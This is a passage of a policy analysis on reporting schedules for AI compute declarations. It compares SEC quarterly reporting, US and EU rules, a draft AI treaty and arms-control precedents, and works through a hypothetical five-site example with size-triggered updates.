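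The comment period on the SEC's proposal ended on 6 July. According to Zach (2026), in *US regulators want to make corporate earnings reports less frequent*, no federal rule proposal has ever generated so much opposition. In October an SEC spokesperson told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the agency had nothing to share on timing, and the rule was still a proposal in late November. Final rules from the SEC's wider program of changes for public companies are expected in early 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026).

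### What the reports cost

The SEC estimates that a company spends about $110,000 on each quarterly report (10-Q), made up of 135 hours of work at $616 an hour and $27,000 in outside costs. A company that switched would replace its three 10-Qs a year with one semiannual report (10-S) costing $132,000, so it would spend 60 percent less than the $330,000 it now spends on interim reports. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* gives the SEC's estimate of the total benefit as $394 million a year. If all of that comes from these savings, the SEC expects about 1,990 companies to switch, a third of the 5,976 it counts as filing quarterly.

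Companies' own estimates vary much more. In the Nasdaq survey, the average cost of quarterly reporting was about $335,000 a quarter, but the median was $75,000, because a few companies reported very large sums. The median company spent 300 staff hours a quarter, more than twice the SEC's figure. Companies chose whether to take part, and those with the strongest complaints may have been the most likely to answer.

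Audit fees give firmer evidence. In Canada, where companies can choose whether to have an accountant review their quarterly reports, Bédard and Courteau (2015) found that companies that had the reviews paid 18 percent more in annual audit fees. In Israel, Bar-Hava (2021) found that small listed companies paid 16 percent less for auditing after they switched from quarterly to half-yearly reports.

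Companies would save less if they still had to prepare quarterly figures for other readers. Lenders often require them as a condition of a loan. Banks that sell a company's new securities usually want written assurance from its accountants. The accountants can give assurance about recent changes only if they have reviewed or audited accounts less than 135 days old. Legal 500's *What Public Companies Need To Know* (2026) reports that speakers at a conference doubted the savings would be large, because companies that continued to publish quarterly results might have to expand those announcements.

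Many companies already publish their results separately from the 10-Q. Larger companies issue an earnings announcement with 92 percent of their 10-Qs, and smaller ones with 56 percent. Li and Ramesh (2009) found that share prices reacted to a quarterly report only if the company had not already announced its earnings. So investors want the figures promptly and may care less about which document contains them.

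### What happened when the frequency changed

Britain made quarterly reports compulsory in 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal studied listed companies through both changes. According to the SEC's summary, they found no statistically significant effect of the requirement on how much companies invested. More analysts followed companies after the requirement took effect. By the end of 2015, fewer than 10 percent of companies had stopped issuing quarterly reports, and those that stopped lost some of their analysts.

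Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, by contrast, found that more frequent reporting was associated with a large decline in investment. They studied American companies that moved from annual to half-yearly reports, and then to quarterly ones, between 1950 and 1970. They concluded that more frequent reporting had most likely led managers to focus on the short term.

The content of the reports may explain much of the difference. British quarterly statements only had to explain the main events of the period and describe the company's finances in general terms. Many contained no sales or earnings figures. The half-yearly reports that American companies filed from 1955 had to state sales and net income. A manager who expects investors to judge the next profit figure has a reason to cut spending before it appears, but a general description creates much less pressure to do so.

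The two studies also measured different changes. British companies were already reporting twice a year, while some of the American companies had reported only once. Some American companies also chose to report more often, and they may have differed from those that waited until the law required it. Butler and colleagues (2007) analyzed 28,824 observations from 1950 to 1973 and found that share prices reflected earnings news faster at companies that had chosen to report more often. They found no significant improvement at companies that the 1970 rule had forced to change.

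Later studies have not settled the question. Ernstberger and colleagues (2017) found that European companies required to move from half-yearly to quarterly reports were more likely to overproduce and to cut discretionary spending, both of which can raise short-term profits. In Singapore, only companies above a certain size had to report quarterly, so Kajüter and colleagues (2019) could compare those just above and just below the threshold. They found no sign of short-sighted investment, but the requirement lowered the value of smaller companies without clearly giving investors better information.

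Studies more consistently find that longer intervals leave some investors less well informed. Stoumbos (2023) found that the gap between better- and worse-informed investors grows steadily after each earnings announcement and shrinks at the next, much as a declaration's age grows until it is updated. With half-yearly reports, the gap was wider in the second three months of each period. Using data from 49 countries, Filip and colleagues (2024) found that analysts' forecasts were more accurate where quarterly reports were compulsory, especially where information was hard to obtain. Singapore is an exception. Countries that require quarterly reports may also differ from others in ways that help analysts.

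When Austria stopped requiring quarterly reports from companies in its top market segment, few companies dropped them entirely, but most left out the explanatory notes, according to Bornemann and colleagues (2025). A count of reports would have shown little change even though readers were getting less information.

Chiorean and colleagues (2025) found that American companies that made larger changes to the text of their 10-Qs had lower share returns when they filed and over the following quarter. If investors had understood the changes at once, prices should have adjusted immediately. As with BWC returns, publishing a document does not ensure that people read it carefully.

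### What applies to AI compute

The SEC's figures suggest that the cost of reporting rises almost in proportion to the number of reports, because a report covering six months costs only a fifth more than one covering three. The cost of compute declarations would probably rise in the same way, but each quarterly declaration would cost far less than a 10-Q, because a list of chips, power supplies and operators requires no tax calculations or legal review of risks.

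The filing lag is the most useful figure to apply to compute declarations. Thousands of companies close their accounts, have an accountant review them and file within 40 or 45 days of the quarter's end. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which operate some of the largest AI data centers, already do this. Counting chips should be simpler, so companies should not need the 90 to 135 days that the arms-control regimes allow, though a government would still need time to check and combine the returns. Companies also have strong reasons to file on time, since a stock exchange can start proceedings against a late filer. States face less pressure and might not meet the same deadline as reliably.

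Securities law also shows how event reports and periodic reports can complement each other. A company reports a sudden change within days in an 8-K, while gradual changes appear in its 10-Q. A data center that added a few hundred chips a week might never trigger an event report, just as a slow decline in sales might not. To avoid the gap in the rule on quarterly results, a duty to report new capacity should depend on the chips being installed, not on whether the company announces them.

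The findings on investment are much harder to apply to compute declarations. Managers may cut spending because a disappointing quarter lowers the share price, but a government filing a declaration has no share price. A listed data-center operator might worry about investors' reactions if its chip counts were public, though confidential returns would largely remove that concern. An operator that wanted to appear smaller might still delay a delivery until after the reference date, for example from 30 March to 2 April, much as a company can move spending from one quarter to the next.

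A compute treaty might lose more by dropping quarterly returns than Britain did by ending its requirement for quarterly company reports. Companies there kept publishing them after the law changed, probably because they wanted investors' money and analysts' attention. Rival states might see an advantage in saying less, as many BWC members seem to when they keep completed returns from the public. Without a requirement, states might provide quarterly figures only when the figures suited them.

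Better satellite images would not necessarily make up for less frequent declarations. Katona and colleagues (2025) found that when some sophisticated investors gained access to satellite images of retailers, the information gap between them and other investors widened. They found little evidence that the information reached share prices any sooner. States also differ in their access to satellites and in how many analysts they have to interpret the images. With fewer declarations, the best-equipped states could still estimate their rivals' capacity, while the others would know less than before.

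## Update schedules written or proposed for AI compute

A few laws and drafts set a reporting interval for AI clusters or data centers. The regular intervals range from 90 days to a year, and the drafters rarely explain them. The most detailed American text is a 2024 proposal. The European Union has a reporting law in force, but it is meant to measure energy use, not AI capacity.

### The US Commerce Department's quarterly notices

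In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that develop very large AI models or hold large computing clusters. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent out a mandatory survey in January 2024. On 11 September it published a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would require regular reports.

The draft covered US citizens, permanent residents and companies, including their foreign branches, and anyone else located in the United States. They would have to notify BIS if they were training a model with more than 10^26 calculations or acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large computing cluster, or if they planned to do either within six months. A cluster counted as large if its machines shared a network faster than 300 gigabits a second and it could in theory perform more than 10^20 calculations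 a second for AI training.

The draft doesn't specify the numerical precision for its threshold. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 9.9 × 10^14 calculations a second at 16-bit precision, so about 101,000 chips would reach the threshold. At 8-bit precision the chip is twice as fast, so half as many would be enough. Colossus, which opened with 100,000 H100s, would be just below the threshold at 16-bit precision and at about twice the threshold at 8-bit.

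Notices would be due 15 days after each quarter ends, on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Each would cover plans for the next six months, so the April notice would list everything planned until 15 October. Because successive notices would overlap by three months, a cluster planned well in advance would appear in two of them, and BIS could see whether it had been delayed. According to the explanatory notes, reports would also cover the quarter just ended, but the draft's clause on timing mentions only plans.

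BIS would respond to each notice with questions. The company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete filing and seven days to clarify an answer. BIS set no deadline for sending its questions. If it received a notice on 15 April and sent questions that day, the answers would be due by 15 May.

The listed topics for these questions concern models: training plans, security, ownership of the trained model and safety test results. The list omits each cluster's location and total computing power, which Biden's order had also called for. These are the core entries of an AI compute declaration, and BIS could still ask about them.

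### When a company stops building

A company that had filed a notice and then had no further activity to report would have to affirm this in each of the next seven quarters. It could then stop filing until it had something new to report. The CWC similarly requires a Schedule 2 plant to declare zeros for two years.

But the draft requires companies to report acquiring a cluster, but not continuing to own one. Suppose a company completes a cluster of 150,000 H100s and reports it for the last time on 15 July 2025. If it builds nothing more and trains no very large model, it sends seven affirmations, from October 2025 to April 2027, and then stops reporting, even though the chips might still be running. The draft also doesn't specify whether adding chips to an existing cluster counts as developing one.

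In the explanatory notes, the company affirms that it has no additions, updates or changes since its last report, which is a no-change return. But the affirmation in the regulation is closer to a nil return. For a company with a large, finished cluster, a no-change return would keep the declared figure current, whereas a nil return would not cover that figure.

The draft was still not final in mid-November 2024, according to the entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI rules. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the instruction BIS had been carrying out.

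### Is a quarterly forecast early enough?

BIS said it chose its interval to give the government timely information and companies a regular, less burdensome schedule they could plan around. That is a sensible argument for fixed dates, but it would support monthly or half-yearly notices equally well. BIS invited comments on the frequency and gave no reason for looking six months ahead.

The quarterly dates suit new sites better than BIS's explanation suggests. The longest gap between two notices is 92 days. A company that decided to build a cluster the day after one notice would have to include the plan in the next, so if the project took more than about three months, BIS would hear of it before it was finished. That would include Colossus, which xAI claims took 122 days.

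Installing chips in a hall that already has power could be faster. Nvidia reports 19 days between Colossus's first rack and the start of training. If a company needed only that long, BIS might not hear of the cluster until 73 days after training began. But the company would probably have ordered the chips much earlier. Epoch AI estimates that a large chip delivery takes about six months, which is also the draft's forecast period.

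The notices would have taken fairly little time. BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year and thought that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. With 15 companies, that is about 83 hours each per quarter, compared with the SEC's estimate of 135 hours for a quarterly financial report. Companies would probably spend much of that time answering questions about models, so a plain count of chips should take less.

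### Europe's annual energy returns

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators of data centers whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts to report annually. About 700 H100s, at 700 watts each, would reach that level, and fewer would be needed once the other equipment is counted. The regulation covers far smaller sites than the American draft.

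Operators report on the previous calendar year by 15 May, the same deadline as annual updates under the Additional Protocol, so the information gets just as old before the next update. No event triggers an earlier report. The first deadline was originally 15 May 2024, but DatacenterDynamics' *Emissions reporting scheme for European data centers approved* reports that it was moved to 15 September.

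The reports include the site's location, operator, floor area, energy and water use, and installed computing power in kilowatts. If the installed power changed during the year, the operator gives a weighted average. Suppose a site has 100 megawatts until the end of September and 300 megawatts from 1 October. Its time-weighted average for the year is about 150 megawatts. The operator files that figure the following May, when the site has had 300 megawatts for more than seven months. A figure for 31 December would have shown the 300 megawatts.

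Server capacity does have a reference date of 31 December, but the regulation measures it with a server benchmark score and doesn't require operators to report the number or type of AI chips. The figure may also leave out older machines. According to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, guidance from the trade association EUDCA, operators only have to report the capacity of equipment installed after 6 June 2024.

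The Commission and the member state concerned receive the figures for each site and must keep them confidential. The public sees only national and EU totals and averages, and the number of sites in each size category. The highest category begins at 10 megawatts, so it would include both an 11-megawatt site and a gigawatt campus.

The regulation includes no reason for making reports annual. The European Commission says it needs more transparency to measure the sites' energy consumption and environmental impact. Annual reporting suits that purpose because cooling needs vary with the seasons, so a site's quarterly efficiency figure would depend heavily on the weather, but this argument doesn't apply to chip counts.

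A planned amendment would keep the annual cycle. According to the law firm Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a draft published on 2 July 2026 would give each site a sustainability label valid for one year, with the first labels due by 15 August 2027. Operators could also report voluntarily on sites still being designed or built, which would give officials some notice of new capacity. The draft would exempt data centers that support defense, and it still needed approval from the member states and the European Parliament.

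### The AI Act's two-week notice

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act sets a much shorter deadline, triggered by an event. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose AI model meets the Act's test for systemic risk, or after the company learns that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets the test if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The notification duty has applied since August 2025.

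The two-week deadline may be shorter than the filing lags in arms control, but a training run can finish before it passes. At 8-bit precision and half their rated speed, 100,000 H100s would perform 10^25 calculations in about 28 hours. However, developers usually plan large runs in advance, so the two weeks should often start before training does.

The notice covers a model rather than a site, so a developer that rents chips in three countries would notify the Commission about one model, and the owners of the chips would have nothing to report under this article. A data center that only runs existing models would never trigger a notice, however many chips it added. The notice could still help officials check a compute declaration, since a very large training run requires a cluster that some operator should have declared.

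### Export licenses as a record of deliveries

Export controls give governments information about chips when they cross a border. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses to export advanced AI chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). License applications describe planned deliveries, so they don't show whether the buyer still has the chips a year later or how many chips American companies have installed in the United States.

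The legal basis has also been unstable. By mid-2026 the Commerce Department was not enforcing the rule's new requirements and still planned to rescind it formally, according to BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*. The department had also drafted a rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to any country, but it withdrew the draft in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). A treaty body that relied on license records to update its chip counts could lose them whenever a government changed its export policy.

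### A treaty register renewed every 90 days

Drafts of an AI treaty are still uncommon. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrows principles from the CWC and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, noted that few people had tried to write a concrete proposal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers want governments to halt work toward superintelligent AI, has written a longer draft with detailed reporting dates.

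The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require each state to submit a register of its chip clusters within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force. The register would cover every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents and list the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The state would update the register at least every 90 days.

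Two other duties depend on events. A state must give at least 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, at home or abroad, and wait for the treaty's technical body to approve the transfer. It must also report any training run above 10^22 calculations before it starts. Runs above 10^24 would be illegal unless the technical body authorized an exception.

The notice of transfers makes the interval between registers less important. An operator with undeclared chips could not excuse them by saying they would appear in the next register, because the state should have announced their arrival two weeks in advance. Inspectors can check the count in each new register against the previous count and the approved transfers. Broken chips stay in the accounts until the technical body certifies their destruction, so an operator can't explain a shortage by saying that some chips failed.

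The draft requires each update to the register to be "accurate" but sets no reference date or filing lag. If a state filed on the day of the count, the figures would never be more than 90 days old. At the growth rate of 2.5-fold a year used earlier, true capacity would then exceed the declared figure by at most about 25 percent. With a 30-day lag, the excess could reach 35 percent. Growth would probably be slower under this treaty, since its governing council could limit chip production. The 90-day limit also doesn't match companies' quarterly records, because some quarters have 92 days.

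Scher and colleagues explain at length why they chose a threshold of 16 chips, but not why they chose 90 days. They describe many of the draft's numbers as best guesses that need further study. Some of the dates also conflict. The treaty text gives states 120 days to register every covered cluster, but in an appendix they expect the smallest ones to be registered only in the second year.

They give figures for training speed but don't use them to test the interval between registers. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents would need 117 days to reach the limit of 10^24 calculations, but a cluster of 1,000 would need only 12. Any cluster of more than about 130 H100-equivalents could therefore complete an illegal training run between two registers. The draft accordingly relies on continuous monitoring at each site to check how the chips are used. Operators might also have to declare their workloads,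 and the technical body would decide how.

### The intervals compared

An appendix by Scher and colleagues describes stages by which governments might build up to the full treaty. In the second stage, the United States and China would exchange confidential disclosures once a year, including the locations and capacities of their data centers. The stages are a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

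| Text | Who reports what | Regular interval and lag | Event trigger | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US draft rule, 2024 | Companies and individuals: very large training runs and new clusters | Quarterly, 15 days, with a six-month forecast | None | Proposal; the order behind it ended in 2025 |
| EU energy reporting, 2024 | Operators: power, energy and water use at sites of 500 kilowatts or more | Annual, 135 days | None | In force |
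| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Developers: models that meet the test for systemic risk | None | Within two weeks | In force |
| Scher and colleagues, full treaty | States: clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Every 90 days, no lag given | 14 days before a transfer; before a training run above 10^22 calculations | Private proposal |
| Scher and colleagues, second stage | United States and China: data-center locations and capacities, AI systems | Annual, no lag given | Before major training runs and deployments | Hypothetical scenario |

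Of the two texts in force, one provides for slow reporting on sites and the other for fast reporting on models, so a government would not learn promptly from either that a data center had doubled its chips. The American draft would have come closer to providing this information promptly, at least for new clusters, and its 15-day reporting lag is much shorter than those of the three arms-control regimes. If its notices had stated installed capacity at the end of each quarter, the latest figure would never have been more than 107 days old. At 2.5-fold annual growth, true capacity would be about 31 percent higher than a figure of that age.

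An annual exchange between the United States and China would be much less precise. It might still be worthwhile as a first step, since it would give each government a baseline to compare with satellite images.

Thresholds can go out of date as well. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given AI capability falls threefold each year. Unless the treaty's ban on research slowed that trend, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years to give the same protection. The head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

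The American threshold of 10^20 calculations a second would cover more companies each year as clusters grew if it stayed fixed. BIS expected this and planned to update the threshold, which might keep the number of companies down. But if BIS raised it, a cluster that had not changed could drop out of the reports.

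## Building a schedule for AI compute declarations

No law in force requires prompt notice when a data center doubles its chips. Anyone designing such a requirement must decide which facts states have to declare, how large an error is tolerable, how often each fact needs an update and how long governments have to file. The rules must also cover sudden changes, periods without change and full restatements of the declaration.

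Two arms-control treaties are useful models because they combined regular declarations with reports of individual changes. START, signed in 1991, limited American and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, limited tanks, aircraft and other non-nuclear weapons.

### What to declare, and how exactly

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that companies declare their ownership and use of large computing clusters, and describes ownership as the less sensitive of the two. States would therefore probably agree more easily to declare hardware than workloads. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of data centers, because secret data centers appear hard to detect. If declarations listed the chips at each site by type, analysts could add up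 a country's chips and compare the total with chip deliveries.

The size at which a state must declare a site is a separate decision, but whatever the limit, the rules must define the quantity they use. A 2026 application to the California Energy Commission describes a data center with 40 backup generators of 3 megawatts each, or 120 megawatts in all, but gives the project's capacity as 99 megawatts. In an older application to the commission, the generators' combined rating also exceeded 99 megawatts, but they could not produce more than that together, and the extra generators were spares. An AI compute declaration should likewise specify whether spare chips count and at which numerical precision operators rate chip speed.

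The tolerable error depends on how close a country is to any limit it has accepted. New START, a later treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia's last declared figure was close to that limit when it stopped sending data in February 2023. According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), American officials were highly confident that Russia did not exceed the treaty's limits on a large scale in 2024, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number at times.

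A compute treaty could have the same problem. Suppose it allowed a country a million H100-equivalents and the country had declared 850,000. A 25 percent tolerance would let the true figure reach 1,062,500, which is over the limit, while a 10 percent tolerance would keep it to at most 935,000. The treaty could therefore set a tolerance of 25 percent in general and 10 percent near a limit.

### An interval for each fact

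The following schedule gives each fact an interval that roughly suits its rate of change.

| Fact | Regular update | Earlier report |
|---|---|---|
| Chips by type, and total capacity | Quarterly, always with a new count | When capacity differs by 25 percent from the latest figure on file |
| Power available on site | Quarterly, "no change" allowed | None |
| Operator and main users | Quarterly, "no change" allowed | Within 10 days of a change |
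| Location and boundaries | Annual | 30 days before chips arrive at a new site |
| Planned expansions in the next six months | Quarterly | None |

A 30-day filing lag would give companies 15 days to count and governments 15 days to check. START's *Protocol on Notifications* set a precedent by requiring complete data within 30 days after each six-month period. Even with this lag, figures from quarterly returns alone would fall outside the 25 percent tolerance if capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, so the schedule also needs a size trigger.

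Under the CFE treaty's *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information*, states exchanged data on 15 December with figures effective on the following 1 January, so they had to predict their holdings about two weeks ahead. An army can usually do this, but a data-center operator waiting for a delivery may not be able to.

### Updates triggered by size

Under a size trigger, an operator files a new figure whenever true capacity differs from the last declared figure by a chosen percentage, d. If d is 25 percent and the declared figure is 100,000, the operator has to report when capacity rises to 125,000 or falls to 75,000. After a report of 125,000, the next one is due at 156,250 or 93,750.

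If capacity grows steadily, each report is larger than the one before by a factor of 1 + d. After n reports the total growth is (1 + d)^n. Setting this equal to g, the growth over one year, gives

n = ln(g) / ln(1 + d).

| Trigger | Reports a year, g = 2.0 | g = 2.5 | g = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 7.3 | 9.6 | 12.5 |
| 25 percent | 3.1 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| 50 percent | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

At g = 2.5, a 25 percent trigger produces about as many reports as a quarterly schedule. The trigger saves work only when growth is uneven. Engineers who design sensor networks call this method "send-on-delta". *New Control Paradigms for Resources Saving* finds that, for the same accuracy, send-on-delta needs as many reports as a fixed schedule if the quantity changes at a constant rate, and fewer otherwise. *Efficiency of Event-Based Sampling According to Error Energy Criterion* (Miskowicz, 2010)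 describes such methods as attractive for quantities that are constant most of the time and change in short bursts.

Data centers often grow in bursts. Suppose a site doubles its capacity smoothly over one month and doesn't change for the rest of the year. During that month it grows by 25 percent about every ten days. A fixed schedule that kept growth between reports to 25 percent would need a report about every ten days all year, or about 37 reports. A rule that required a report only after each 25 percent increase would need three.

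*Basic Send-on-Delta Sampling for Signal Tracking-Error Reduction* finds that the method generally follows a changing quantity more closely than a comparable fixed schedule, but that the number of messages is very hard to work out in advance. A treaty body would likewise find it hard to predict how many reports it would receive, and so how many analysts to hire.

The rule must also specify which earlier figure a change is measured from. The CFE protocol required states to report any change of 10 percent or more in a unit's equipment since the last annual exchange. Suppose a state listed a unit with 100 tanks in that exchange and reported 112 in March. If the unit received one more tank in April, it was still more than 10 percent above the annual figure, and the wording doesn't make clear whether the state had to report again. Measuring from the latest reported figure avoids the problem.

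CFE states had to report their actual holdings after a change, which is better than reporting only the amount added because if one notice goes missing, the next still gives the correct total.

Both treaties gave states five days to report a change. Governments that have to wait for a company's count might need ten.

### When nothing has changed

Under a size trigger, silence implies that a quantity is still within d of its last reported value, provided the sender would have reported a larger change. *Microgrid Optimal State Estimation Over IoT Wireless Sensor Networks With Event-Based Measurements* (2019) uses this inference to estimate a quantity between reports. Semtech, a chip company, warns that a sensor designed to report only changes may be silent because its battery has run out, and recommends regular "heartbeat" messages. A silent government may likewise have lost the official who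 handles its declarations, or decided to stop cooperating.

The schedule would be built around a quarterly confirmation that declarations are still current. Every six months, START required full data for all but six of its annexes, for which a state could instead write that nothing had changed. A compute declaration could similarly allow "no change" for power and operators but require a chip count.

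The count also shows changes too small to set off the trigger, which send-on-delta misses, as Miskowicz notes. But an operator could raise a site from 100,000 to 120,000 H100-equivalents in January, run it at that level for two months and remove the additional chips before the count on 31 March. The return should therefore also include the highest capacity since the previous return, as the CWC requires for stocks of Schedule 1 chemicals.

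Once a year, the return for 31 December would be a full restatement.

### One country, five sites

To compare schedules, consider an invented country with five data centers. Capacity is in H100-equivalents.

| Site | 31 December 2026 | Changes in 2027 | 31 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor, expanding fast | 100,000 | 160,000 on 10 March; 240,000 on 15 July; 320,000 on 5 November | 320,000 |
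| River, delayed | 0 | Due to open on 1 June; opens on 12 October | 80,000 |
| Airport, unchanged | 60,000 | None | 60,000 |
| University, growing slowly | 50,000 | 55,000 on 20 February; 60,000 on 20 May; 66,000 on 20 August | 66,000 |
| Mill, shrinking | 40,000 | Sells 15,000 on 5 September | 25,000 |
| Country | 250,000 | | 551,000 |

If the country follows the schedule above, with a 25 percent trigger, and always files on the last permitted day, it makes nine filings before the next full restatement on 30 January 2028.

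| Filing in 2027 | Content | Declared total afterwards | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Full restatement for 31 December; River to open on 1 June | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| 20 March | Harbor now 160,000 | 310,000 | 315,000 |
| 30 April | Counts for 31 March; River now to open on 1 August | 315,000 | 315,000 |
| 25 July | Harbor now 240,000 | 395,000 | 400,000 |
| 30 July | Counts for 30 June; River now to open on 12 October | 400,000 | 400,000 |
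| 15 September | Mill now 25,000 | 385,000 | 391,000 |
| 22 October | River now 80,000 | 465,000 | 471,000 |
| 30 October | Counts for 30 September | 471,000 | 471,000 |
| 15 November | Harbor now 320,000 | 551,000 | 551,000 |

The return of 30 July gives Harbor's capacity as 160,000, because that was its capacity on 30 June. This older figure must not replace the 240,000 filed on 25 July. The same problem arises with River on 30 October.

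The percentage gap between the true and declared national totals is largest between 15 and 25 July, when the true total of 400,000 is 27 percent higher than the declared 315,000. Outside the ten-day periods allowed for reporting large changes, the gap never exceeds 2 percent.

Gaps at single sites are larger. For ten days in March, Harbor has 60 percent more capacity than declared, and for ten days in October, River runs with a declared capacity of zero. When chips arrive in large batches, the trigger limits how long an error lasts but not how large it is. Requiring notice before operators switch on the chips would close these gaps, though plans can still change after the notice.

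### Four schedules compared

The same country could instead file one return a year, file a full return every quarter, or combine forecasts and reports as the CWC does. For a fair comparison, suppose that all returns on past activity are due 30 days after the period they cover. In the CWC-style option, the annual forecast would be due on 1 November and would include Harbor's March expansion and River's June opening. Only unplanned increases of at least 25 percent would require an amendment, filed five days in advance.

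| Schedule | Filings in the year from 30 January 2027 | Greatest age of a figure | Largest percentage error in the national total | First missed date if filing stops after 30 January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual return only | 1 | 395 days | True figure 120 percent higher, for 86 days | 30 January 2028 |
| Quarterly full return | 4 | 122 days | True figure 47 percent higher, for 18 days | 30 April 2027 |
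| Forecast, amendments, past-year report | 4 | 395 days for confirmed facts | Expected figure 22 percent too high, for 44 days | 1 November 2027 |
| Event reports, quarterly confirmation, annual restatement | 9 | 122 days, or 10 for large changes | True figure 27 percent higher, for 10 days | 30 April 2027 |

The forecast does surprisingly well, partly by luck, but it overstates the country's capacity by at least 15 percent from 1 June to 12 October because River's delay doesn't require an amendment. After River opens, the forecast total is almost exactly right, but only because it is 16,000 too low for University and 15,000 too high for Mill. An inspector at either site would find a number of chips that doesn't match the forecast.

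Event-driven reporting is the most accurate of the four schedules but also the most revealing. An annual return gives rivals one snapshot. Quarterly returns also show how fast each site is growing, and event reports date each large expansion to within days. Forecasts reveal plans that a company may not have told its customers or competitors about. The event-driven schedule here includes six-month plans, so it reveals those as well as the dates of expansions. A designer could leave out the plans, but readers would then have no warning of River's opening or its delays.

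It also requires the most reading, though many of the filings are short. If 40 countries resembled this one, the treaty body would receive 360 filings a year, with about four notices arriving each week and 40 returns around each quarterly deadline. Under the annual schedule it would receive only 40 returns, all at the end of January. Software could sort the notices and compare the counts, but analysts would still have to investigate the differences, and a body with as few staff as the BWC's office could not keep up.

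### How operators and governments could defeat the schedule

Any limit gives operators a reason to stay just below it. California licenses power plants, including data centers' backup generators, but can exempt those under 100 megawatts. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data Centers in California* (2026), the exemption partly explains why all of the state's existing data centers use less than 100 megawatts.

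Under a 25 percent trigger, an operator could add 24 percent to its capacity each quarter and never file an event report, because each quarterly count resets the starting point. Its capacity would grow 2.4-fold in a year. The quarterly counts would show a series of increases just below the trigger. A second trigger, set at 50 percent above the last annual restatement, would require a report at the second increase.

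An operator could also split an expansion between two places. In New Mexico, a lawyer for an environmental group accused developers of splitting a data-center power project into eastern and western parts to avoid regulation, according to Microgrid Knowledge's *Gas-Fired Microgrid for Project Jupiter Data Center Campus Draws Ire of Environmentalists*. Some laws make such splitting worthwhile. Florida's 50-megawatt threshold for large data centers includes separate companies that share one location but excludes one customer's combined load at several locations, according to the Florida State University College of Law.

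The CFE protocol let states treat small units within 15 kilometers of each other as being in one place. A compute treaty could require operators to count neighboring buildings as one site, and could apply the trigger to each operator's national total as well as to each site. Electricity records would help find sites that an operator had left out. Scher and colleagues consider these records less sensitive than other intelligence, so governments could share them more readily.

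Vague forecasts are harder to punish because their ranges are typically so wide, or their dates so loose, that almost any outcome fits. The US federal regulation *Advance declaration requirements for additionally planned production of Schedule 3 chemicals* (eCFR) partly addresses this. A company must amend its forecast if planned production rises above the declared range, or if it passes the threshold for inspections, even within the range.

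For data centers, each forecast could give one capacity figure and one month for each expansion. The treaty body could then compare forecasts with results and ask governments with consistently poor forecasts to explain them. It should not penalize honest delays like River's, or operators will make their forecasts vaguer.

When a government collects data from companies late, its return leaves out sites or repeats old figures. National law should therefore set a deadline for companies that falls before the government's own. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Additional Protocol*, American companies must report their nuclear-related activities by 31 January. That leaves the government 104 days before its own deadline of 15 May, which is more time than a quarterly schedule could allow. If some companies are late, the government should file the figures it has and name the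 missing sites, and the treaty body should not count the return as complete until the rest arrive.

A trigger that is too sensitive would bury important changes among trivial ones. START required notice of each change in the declared data, which was manageable for large missiles, but chips are far more numerous. An operator that replaced 1 percent of its 300,000 chips each year would make about eight changes a day. Even a 25 percent trigger is too sensitive for small sites, because a site with 1,000 chips would reach it by adding 250. The rule could exempt any change smaller than 1 percent of the country's total and leave it for the next quarterly count.

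Minor administrative changes can also wait. An American chemical company that changes only the purpose of its Schedule 3 production doesn't have to amend its forecast, but it should include the new purpose if it has to amend the forecast for another reason. Companies have 15 days to correct the information in a Schedule 3 declaration but 30 days to update company details, according to the eCFR's *Deadlines for Submission of Schedule 3 Declarations, Reports, and Amendments*.

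### The case for a slower schedule

START and New START each set a strict schedule for two nuclear powers that were counting their own weapons, but a compute treaty might bind dozens of governments that depend on private companies for their figures. About a quarter of the states that filed CWC reports for 2024 missed an annual deadline, and half of the BWC contact points polled needed two weeks or more to prepare an annual return. A small country with one data center might have to train officials for a task that takes only a few days each quarter.

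If states often filed late, a missing declaration would also be less useful as a warning. An annual deadline that almost every state met could therefore provide a more reliable warning than a quarterly one that many missed, although the warning would come later.

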